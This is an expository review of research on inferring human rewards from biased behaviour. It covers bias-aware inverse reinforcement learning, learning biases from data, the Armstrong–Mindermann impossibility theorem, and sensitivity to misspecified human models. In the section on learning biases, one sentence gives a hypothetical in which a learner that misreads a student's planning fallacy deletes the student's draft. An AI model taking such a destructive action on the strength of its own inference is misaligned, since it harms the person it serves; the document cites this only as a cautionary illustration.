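Each of these programs handles one or two errors, and psychologists have described a great many. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, generated a range of them by editing the *Bellman equation*, which defines how a perfect planner values a state:

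value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of the average of [reward now + γ × value of the next state]

In the earlier task with a gate, a bench and a door, the bench has a value of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going from the gate straight to the door is worth 4, and going by way of the bench is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The gate's value is the larger of the two, 4.5. Repeating this calculation until the values stop changing solves the task. Changing a term in the calculation gives a planner that makes consistent errors.

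| Term | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy rationality |
| Averaging over outcomes | Likely outcomes seem certain, or all outcomes equally likely | Misjudged control over chance |
| Averaging over outcomes | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Large rewards shrink, and losses count differently from gains | Prospect bias |
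| Sum of present and future | The best moment counts instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount | A lower γ, a limit on steps ahead, or hyperbolic discounting | Three forms of short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues tested the results on 20 random tasks, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated demonstrators produced trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner computed the exact probability of each candidate.

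When the learner knew the type and strength of the bias, every type except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. Moderate optimism revealed the most, and noisy rationality at β = 10 came third.

A bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about their rewards. In one grid world, a reward of 4 is far away and a smaller reward, worth either 0 or 1, is close by. A perfect planner goes for the 4 in both cases. A person who looks only five steps ahead takes the nearby reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so an observer can infer its value from what they do.

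The same thing happened in a driving simulator with four candidate reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, and the learner typically gave the true one a probability of 0.25, no better than chance. Drivers who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to 0.50.

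Chan and colleagues compared rationality with the best setting of each bias. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so the results don't show that reward functions are generally easier to infer from biased people. Their theorems prove only that there are tasks in which rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function and some irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

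In the second half of their results, the learner treats every demonstrator as noisily rational with β = 10. This assumption did far more damage than any difference between the biases themselves. In some cases it was worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. The two-route example shows how that can happen. The prior gave the truth a probability of one half, and ten trips reduced it to about one in 140,000.

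Correcting for the bias only roughly recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness (a low discount factor γ in place of a limited number of steps) was better than assuming none.

All of these demonstrators were programs. Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter can't work out a real person's reward function without assuming how the person errs. Real people also combine biases, whereas each simulated demonstrator had only one.

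### Learning the bias from data

Choosing a bias by hand is risky when several could explain the same behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. In the paper's hypothetical, the learner then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

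Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's way of planning from data. This can't work without further assumptions, because a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that any reward function fits any behaviour under some way of planning. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the rewards of some tasks are known or that the person is close to optimal.

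They model the person with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. It takes a map and its rewards and returns a policy. Training can adjust either the network, with the rewards held fixed, or the rewards, with the network held fixed, until the policy matches the person's.

Algorithm 1 uses tasks with known rewards:

1. Train the network on those tasks until it plans as the person does, mistakes included.
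2. Freeze the network. For each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the person's.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and relies on the person being nearly optimal:

1. Generate random tasks, solve them perfectly, and train the network to plan the same way.
2. With this network frozen, find rewards that fit the person's behaviour.
3. Starting from there, adjust the network and the rewards together.

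Shah and colleagues tested both on 14-by-14 mazes, with 8,000 simulated policies in each experiment. The demonstrators were an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters (naive and sophisticated), a short-sighted planner, and planners that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows the reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as an average percentage of the maximum.

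| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, no bias learned | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how the demonstrator plans worked better than assuming a way of planning in advance, but Shah and colleagues concluded that using the network lost more performance than learning the bias gained. The table supports this for demonstrators without noise. Learning the bias added almost nothing to a network that assumed optimality, while replacing the network with an exact planner added nine points. The network only approximates planning, and step 2 of Algorithm 1 has to find rewards by working backwards through those approximations.

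The conclusion doesn't hold for noisy demonstrators. The exact planner fell to 9% on two of them, and both algorithms did far better. An exact planner that also allowed for the right amount of noise might have done best, but the experiment didn't include one.

Without its first step, training on perfect solutions, Algorithm 2 recovered only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was better than the full algorithm at predicting the demonstrator's actions in mazes with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. As with the smoker, the learner could predict actions well without having learned the right values.

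Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, remove the planner. Given tasks with known rewards, they train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward:

1. For each training task, record some behaviour, and separately label a sample of states with their rewards.
2. One part of the network turns the recordings into a list of numbers that describes the task.
3. Another part takes this list and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.
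4. For a new task, give the network recordings alone, and train a robot on the rewards it predicts.

On Shah and colleagues' mazes, a version of this method recovered nearly all of the reward for every type of demonstrator, and always equalled or beat Algorithm 1. It used 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for validation. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect it did better because it never has to work backwards through an approximate planner. So the weakness that Shah and colleagues identified was specific to their method, at least when thousands of tasks with known rewards are available.

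The other tests used a simulated robot arm. In the hardest set of recordings, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal instead of the goal. A score of 1 in the table means the arm was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it was no closer than at the start.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
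| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Robot trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less on both tasks. The network also learned from gestures. When the arm reached towards the object's destination but never touched the object, the robot trained on these gestures still scored 0.82 at placing it.

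Noise was harder for this method than bias. An arm that always heads for the mirror image of the goal reveals the goal exactly, once the network has seen enough examples to undo the reflection, whereas random movements destroy information that training cannot restore. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited training tasks, the network's predictions approach the average reward function given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that this average is the best basis for choosing a policy. The proof requires a flexible enough network, training that finds the best fit, and labelled states from every part of the task. Gaps in those labels caused most of the failures in the experiments, because a robot could find states where the network wrongly predicted a high reward.

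It also requires the new behaviour to come from the same source as the training behaviour. A network trained on people who aim for the mirror image of their goal will infer the wrong goal for anyone who aims straight at theirs. This matters because all the recordings came from programs with known goals. An experimenter who wanted recordings of people would have to assign them goals and hope that they make the same errors when they pursue their own.

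The network needs less data if it has less to learn. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained it to predict the goal's position instead of a reward function, 80 tasks gave 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for placing. But someone must know in advance that the reward depends on a position.

### Known errors of unknown strength

Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between assuming a bias and learning everything. Two recent projects compromise by fixing the type of error and estimating its strength for each person.

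*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this to attention. It models a driver who considers only some of the objects on the road when planning. The driver tends to choose a set of objects that leads to a good plan and isn't too large, but habit can bias the choice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may tend to ignore ice. In the paper's example, a perfect planner steers around two icy patches, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars. A learner that assumed the last driver had noticed the ice would have to infer that they don't much mind crashing.

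Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mixture of three tendencies, and estimated the tendencies from 125 trips per driver. The estimates were good for traffic cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to it whatever their tendencies, so the tendencies hardly show in their driving. The tendencies that matter most can therefore be the hardest to measure. A neural-network version also worked on real road scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, again with simulated drivers.

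*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does the same for forgetting. Its simulated person looks at an object in a side room, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards a matching object at the end. At each step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, then acts sensibly on what they still remember.

Different values of θ lead to recognisably different behaviour. With θ = 0, the person looks once and goes. With θ = 0.4, they remember a single sighting after three steps only 22% of the time, so they stay to collect several. With θ = 0.7, they set off, forget, and go back to check. With θ = 1, they guess without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might take the return trip as a sign that the person likes the side room. The courtyard trip that went back to the gate poses the same problem.

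To estimate θ, the program keeps a set of candidate values and, for each, many guesses about what the person currently remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the candidates and guesses under which that action was likely. Within 100 steps the average error in θ fell below 0.01, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that uses the estimate. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to turn.

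Zhu and colleagues' program uses a hundred steps from one person, far less data than Schwarzer and colleagues' 1,280 tasks, but the two aren't directly comparable because the program has only one number to estimate. It starts with a model of the maze and the person's goal, and it uses the same model of forgetting that generated the behaviour. Neither this project nor Banerjee and colleagues' infers a reward function. Both correspond to the first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method, and nobody has yet shown that estimating a person's forgetfulness or inattention improves what a learner infers about their values.

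### Giving less weight to suspect answers

In language-model training the data are comparisons, and annotators have biases of their own. In a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Instead of using a fixed β, Horter and colleagues lower it for individual answers that look biased. A second language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a bias, and the program sets

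β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. In the two-route example, an answer favouring the fast route would normally multiply the odds on hypothesis 1 by 3.3, but with a β of 0.02 it multiplies them by 1.03.

The estimate is about the annotator's choice, not the question, so an annotator with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly keeps full weight. The learner can gain most from such answers.

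Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times out of four. Language models trained with the adjusted β chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The method still needs some correct answers. For some biases, the second language model's judgements were consistently backwards, so the experimenters used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect and reverse them. They also chose the k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. The Linda question has a correct answer, but a question about which of two replies a person prefers often has none to check against. Lowering β only discards information. If every annotator makes the same mistake, the learner will ignore them all and be left with its prior,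 whereas a learner with a correct model of the mistake could still infer what they want.

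## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A learner with a correct model of people's mistakes can infer what they want despite those mistakes. In the methods described so far, that model always came from outside the behaviour it was meant to explain. A programmer wrote it, or an experimenter supplied known rewards or labelled examples. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, a learner cannot infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong, however long it watches them. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

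### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, their term for a human model. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. So that missing data isn't a problem, they give the learner the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible state. The learner has to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

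Suppose a person chooses between carrots and biscuits twice a day, once in a shop and once in their kitchen. They always take carrots in the shop and biscuits in the kitchen. Each choice has a reward between −1 and 1. Most observers would say that this person wants to eat well but gives in to temptation at home.

Any other reward function, such as 1 for biscuits and −1 for carrots, also fits the observed policy. The planner "carrots in the shop and biscuits in the kitchen, whatever the rewards are" produces that policy from every reward function, which proves that even the complete policy rules none of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann see this result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

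A Bayesian learner needs a prior over planners to calculate how probable the behaviour is under a given reward function. If it treats all planners as equally likely, this behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under every reward function, because there are four possible policies. Watching the person therefore doesn't change the learner's beliefs about the reward function.

Amin and Singh removed most of the ambiguity about an optimal person's rewards by changing the environment, but this doesn't work when the person may make errors. If an experimenter adds a restaurant, the planner that ignores rewards still fits the person's behaviour once "soup in the restaurant" is added to its list of actions.

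In the worst case, a robot that has studied a person's complete policy can do no better than one that guesses. Suppose the robot will make both of the day's choices for the person, and one option in each place is worth 1 and the other −1. The best return is 2 and the worst is −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, implies that every policy risks at least half of that. A robot that earns x under one such reward function earns −x under its negative, and the best return is 2 under both. Its regrets are therefore 2 − x and 2 + x, which add up to 4, so at least one of them must be 2 or more. Tossing a coin in both places already limits the regret to 2.

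### Preferring simple explanations

Nobody would seriously propose a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor) does not solve the problem here, although it usually overcomes no-free-lunch theorems of this kind.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They construct three *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the person's behaviour but give no insight into it. The table compares these pairs with the sensible explanation and its negative.

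| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising this reward chooses (shop, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the higher reward in the shop, always takes biscuits in the kitchen | Carrots 1, biscuits −1 | Carrots, carrots |
| Sensible, negated | Takes the lower reward in the shop, always takes biscuits in the kitchen | Carrots −1, biscuits 1 | Biscuits, biscuits |
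| Indifferent | Always takes carrots in the shop and biscuits in the kitchen | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the higher immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Carrots, biscuits |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lower immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Biscuits, carrots |

All five explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly, yet every possible policy is optimal for the robot under at least one of them. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes the degenerate pairs in everyday terms: people are always fully rational, always fully anti-rational, or have no preferences.

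The degenerate pairs are short because each consists of the behaviour plus a few instructions. Suppose the shortest program for a real person's behaviour is a million bits long and each conversion below takes 100 bits.

1. Any program for a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the behaviour once someone adds "apply the planner to the reward function". No pair that fits can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, or it would give a program for the behaviour shorter than the shortest one.
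2. The program for the behaviour becomes the indifferent pair once someone adds "ignore the rewards and do this" and a reward of zero. That pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long.
3. The greedy pair needs "give 1 for what this program does" and a search for the highest number, which is a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs.

So all three are within about 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The negated explanation is just as close to the sensible one, because the two differ only in the signs of the planner and the reward function.

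Economists have an example similar to the greedy pair. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that a trivial reward function, the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action, fits any noisy behaviour perfectly. If someone chooses carrots 88% of the time and biscuits otherwise, carrots get a reward of −0.13 and biscuits −2.12. But Rawat and Rust assume a fixed, noisily rational planner. If the person really plans that way, the trivial function differs from the true one only by shaping, so it still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument leaves the reward function much less constrained because the planner is unknown.

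### How far the simplicity argument holds

The length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions between explanations are short. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

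Small differences in length also matter more than the phrase "within 200 bits" suggests. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a 200-bit difference changes the relative probability of two explanations by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. If the sensible explanation were shorter than the degenerate pairs by that much, Occam's razor would favour it with near certainty. Showing that Occam's razor fails therefore requires showing that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate pairs, not just that those pairs are short.

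This is the weakest part of the argument. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS paper objected that the submitted version gave no upper bound on the complexity the conversions add, and that it assumed without justification that the sensible explanation contains much more information than the behaviour (NeurIPS, 2018). The reply to the second point convinced the referee, who raised the paper's score. The revised paper presents the claim as a conjecture and gives three mostly qualitative arguments for it.

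The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In a 2004 experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price reflects taste and how much reflects the irrelevant number. But this alone proves little, because the behaviour is complicated too. A description of the behaviour already includes the prices, so only the division between taste and error can make the explanation longer than that description.

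Their second argument is that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If competent judges divide the same behaviour into goals and errors differently, the behaviour alone doesn't determine the division, and an explanation has to add it. This is good evidence that information is missing, but it doesn't show how much, since picking one of a thousand possible divisions takes only ten bits.

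Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and haven't found one. This is weak evidence that no simple way exists, because none of them had a complete policy or unlimited computing power.

The conjecture could also be false if, for example, the person visits a thousand shops and kitchens, because "wants carrots, weak at home" may then be the shortest way to generate the whole record. The indifferent pair would have to contain that explanation to work out what the person does, and then add a reward of zero, so it would be slightly longer. Critics in online discussions have similarly objected that, by the same reasoning, physicists could never use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions, since "laws" that list every event would also fit. One answer is that physicists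 can test their laws by predicting new events, whereas here every explanation makes the same predictions.

Even if the conjecture is false, the negated explanation remains a problem. If it and the sensible explanation are equally probable, the average reward function is zero everywhere and the robot has no reason to do anything. If the sign changes make the negated explanation five bits longer, the sensible explanation is 32 times as probable and the robot acts correctly. But in a language whose basic search operation minimises, as many engineering programs do, the negated explanation could be the shorter and more probable one, so the robot's estimate of what the person wants would depend on a convention of notation.

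Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising running time doesn't affect the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. The greedy pair is slow because it has to run the person's whole policy once for every action it scores, but it and the remaining pair can avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails, because a greedy planner and a reward of zero are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in the shop and greedy in the kitchen.

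### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches a decision might get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand beats, and she calls even though Bob has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both lead her to call.

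Alice's program could show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win. But this inference works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no variable names, so an investigator would need another way to establish what its parts represent.

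### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano had described the difficulty less formally in a 2015 essay. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem", as he called it, is to use both to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considered it wide open.

Christiano pointed out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard as mistakes, which is why he called the error model "the main affair". Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but this does not identify the mistakes. In the example, the greedy pair makes perfect predictions, and a robot that adopts its reward function eats the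 biscuits. Similarly, in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments, the most accurate predictor of behaviour recovered almost none of the reward.

Christiano also doubted that there is always an answer. He described human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and thought that cognitive science might eventually show that the question is badly defined. The theorem doesn't address this doubt, because it assumes that the person has a true reward function and shows that behaviour can't reveal it.

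He made an exception for narrow tasks, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Learning to drive from one place to another is such a task, but designing a city probably isn't. This helps to explain how inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can work in practice despite the theorem. Abbeel and Ng's simulated drivers and Ziebart and colleagues' taxi drivers were doing tasks that people are good at, as the researchers assumed. The half-of-maximum bound is a worst case over all reward functions, so it doesn't estimate the error in such applications. One NeurIPS referee complained that the paper used no human data and that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward function.

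Chan and colleagues found that some biased demonstrators reveal more about the reward function than rational ones do if the learner knows the bias, so irrationality itself is not the obstacle. The problem arises when the learner has to infer both the bias and the reward function from the same behaviour.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that no observation of behaviour can establish. They hope that a few will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

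Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans similarly in similar tasks, but they show that this assumption is not enough on its own to separate goals from errors. In every task, someone who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Adding the assumption that the person is near-optimal rules out the minimiser.

In the carrot example, the near-optimality assumption favours the greedy pair, under which the person makes no mistakes, over the sensible explanation, under which half their choices are wrong. If a programmer adds the assumption that a food's value doesn't depend on the room, the person makes one mistake a day whichever food they prefer, and near-optimality doesn't determine which choice is the mistake. Reaching the conclusion that seemed obvious at the start requires another assumption, such as that people choose better in a shop than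 with an open packet in front of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* replaces near-optimality with the weaker assumption that people's choices improve over time, but that wouldn't help with a person who goes on eating the biscuits for years.

Another approach is to study behaviour where the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server wants to win the game. They fixed the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and restricted the form of the servers' beliefs. They could then infer from the directions of the serves how servers think each direction affects their chances. Economists more often assume instead that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer the rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues accept the theorem and also rely on known rewards, as does one of Shah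 and colleagues' algorithms. But behaviour in new tasks, where the rewards are unknown, can't confirm that people still make the same kinds of errors there.

A third possibility is for an algorithm to try to learn the assumptions it needs from people's judgements of one another. People routinely recognise each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree about them. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

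Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers what an algorithm would need to separate goals from errors. More text isn't enough by itself, because writing is behaviour too. A psychology paper on temptation can be treated as evidence about temptation or just as something a person typed. Similarly, a dishonest politician's speech is evidence of what the politician finds useful to say. The algorithm needs some account of what a preference is before it can use the paper as evidence about temptation.

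In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples supply that idea ("this is a bias", "people are at least weakly rational"), and the algorithm can then learn from everything people have written about motives. Programmers may supply these labels implicitly when they correct what look like obvious errors. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that the effect of an irrelevant number on a price is formally very close to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The algorithm would then make large mistakes in cases the labels didn't cover, however intelligent it was. Copying people's ability to interpret each other might not help either, since that ability could be just as entangled with the rest of the brain.

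In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both should reflect the same preferences, so a difference points to a bias in one of them. For example, the person who eats the biscuits may approve of a robot hiding them. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, but someone still has to decide whether the eating or the approval is closer to what the person wants.

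Horter and colleagues' work on biased annotators offers a little evidence for the optimistic scenario, since a few labelled examples were enough to correct a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing. But their questions came from sets designed to provoke known biases, so the experimenters already knew which answers to count as mistakes.

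## How much a slightly wrong model of the human matters

A learner can't work out how a person errs from behaviour alone, so someone has to give it a model of the human, and that model will always be at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function, researchers can expect the inferred rewards to improve as their models do. But if a tiny error can ruin the inference, researchers may never have a model of human psychology accurate enough to rely on.

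Two groups have reached opposite conclusions on this question from different assumptions, so their theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and two papers from 2024 that the usual human models can fail after arbitrarily small errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain conditions the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

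### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate imagine a person whose behaviour follows one human model and a learner that assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function that would produce the person's behaviour under the assumed model. The assumed model is *robust* to the error if every such function is close enough to the true one, whatever the true one is. (The definition also requires that the assumed model works when it is correct, and that it never treats the person's behaviour as impossible.)

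In the 2023 paper, "close enough" means that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |

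The result for noisy rationality is fairly reassuring if the learned reward only has to identify the best policies. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action in each state is still the one they choose most often. But if the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the formula must hold and only the value of β can be wrong.

A wrong β does no harm here because it only rescales the learned rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bound on how far a demonstrator with a different β falls short of what the learner treats as optimal. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so a 50% error in β gives a bound 25 times as large as a 10% error does. Ghosal and colleagues showed that a wrong β can still do harm when data are scarce or the learner combines several kinds of feedback.

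Skalse and Abate also proved that the learned reward function may have different optimal policies from the true one if the learner assumes the wrong discount or the wrong transition probabilities. They thought that a nearly correct discount would "presumably" still give a similar ranking of policies, and left the question for later work. Their next paper showed that the ranking may not be similar even then.

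### A small error in the discount

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a STARC distance, which is 0 for reward functions that rank all policies the same way and 1 for those that rank them in opposite order. A human model is ε-robust to an error if every reward function the learner could infer is within ε of the true one. A distance of 0.5 means two reward functions are practically unrelated, and almost all pairs are about that far apart.

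If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This theorem covers every human model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including perfect optimality and noisy rationality. It requires only that the environment be one where actions affect what happens next.

The three-state task with a gate, a bench and a door shows why. Suppose the person discounts at γ = 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.95. The data might have come from someone with the original rewards, or from someone with those rewards plus shaping from a potential of 1,000 at the bench and 0 elsewhere. The shaping adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 for reaching the bench and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it.

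| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, gate to door | 4 | 4 |
| Reward, gate to bench | 0 | 900 |
| Reward, bench to door | 5 | −995 |
| Return by way of the bench, γ = 0.90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Return by way of the bench, γ = 0.95 | 4.75 | −45.25 |

At 0.90 the additions cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the two people behave identically. At 0.95 they total 900 − 950 = −50, a penalty of 50 for each visit to the bench, so the first person's rewards favour the bench while the second's favour the direct route. A third person, with a potential of −1,000, would also behave identically at 0.90, but at 0.95 their rewards include a bonus of 50 for each visit.

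The learner receives the same data from all three people, so it must infer the same reward function for each. As the potentials grow, the penalty and the bonus become much larger than all the other rewards, and the distance between the second and third people's reward functions approaches 1. The inferred function must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of those two.

Narrowing the gap between the discounts doesn't help. If the learner assumed 0.901, a potential of 1,000 would produce a penalty of only 1, but a potential of 50,000 would bring it back to 50. Judging the result at the person's own discount doesn't help either, because the learner can't distinguish reward functions that differ by shaping at 0.95, and those functions aren't equivalent at 0.90.

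Assuming the wrong discount is harmless if the robot only has to do what the person usually did in the same environment. If the learner assumes noisy rationality, every reward function it could infer makes the person's most frequent action the best one at the assumed discount, so a robot that plans with that discount will choose that action. The error matters when someone wants to know how the person would rank other policies, or wants to use the rewards elsewhere.

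Researchers can't realistically expect to get the discount exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary for general readers, they add that researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

### A small error about the environment

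A parallel theorem covers transition probabilities and uses redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The other three actions slip in the same way. The learner wrongly assumes that the agent always moves in the direction it intends.

Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for landing on either diagonal. Another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for attempting to move right. If rewards on the left are the negatives of those on the right and moving straight up or down earns nothing, the two functions produce identical behaviour on that grid. But if moves are exact, the first function rewards going right and the second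 rewards going left.

The two environments differ greatly in this example, but the theorem holds for any difference, even in the outcome of a single action in a single state. The same mismatch arises when the learner's model of the environment is correct but the person misjudges the environment, as Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander players seemed to do with gravity.

### A small change in behaviour

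The remaining theorem concerns errors of any kind that change the person's behaviour only slightly. Skalse and Abate proved that a human model tolerates such errors if and only if very different reward functions always produce noticeably different behaviour. No continuous human model meets this condition. ("Continuous" means that a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in behaviour, which is true of noisy rationality.)

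A small error in the model of the human can lead to the wrong reward function when the person is nearly indifferent between options. If the fast route is worth 0.01 more than the scenic one, a noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 50.25% of the time; if it is worth 0.01 less, they take it 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions rank the routes in opposite order, but the behaviour they predict differs by only half a percentage point, so a modelling error of that size is enough to mistake one for the other.

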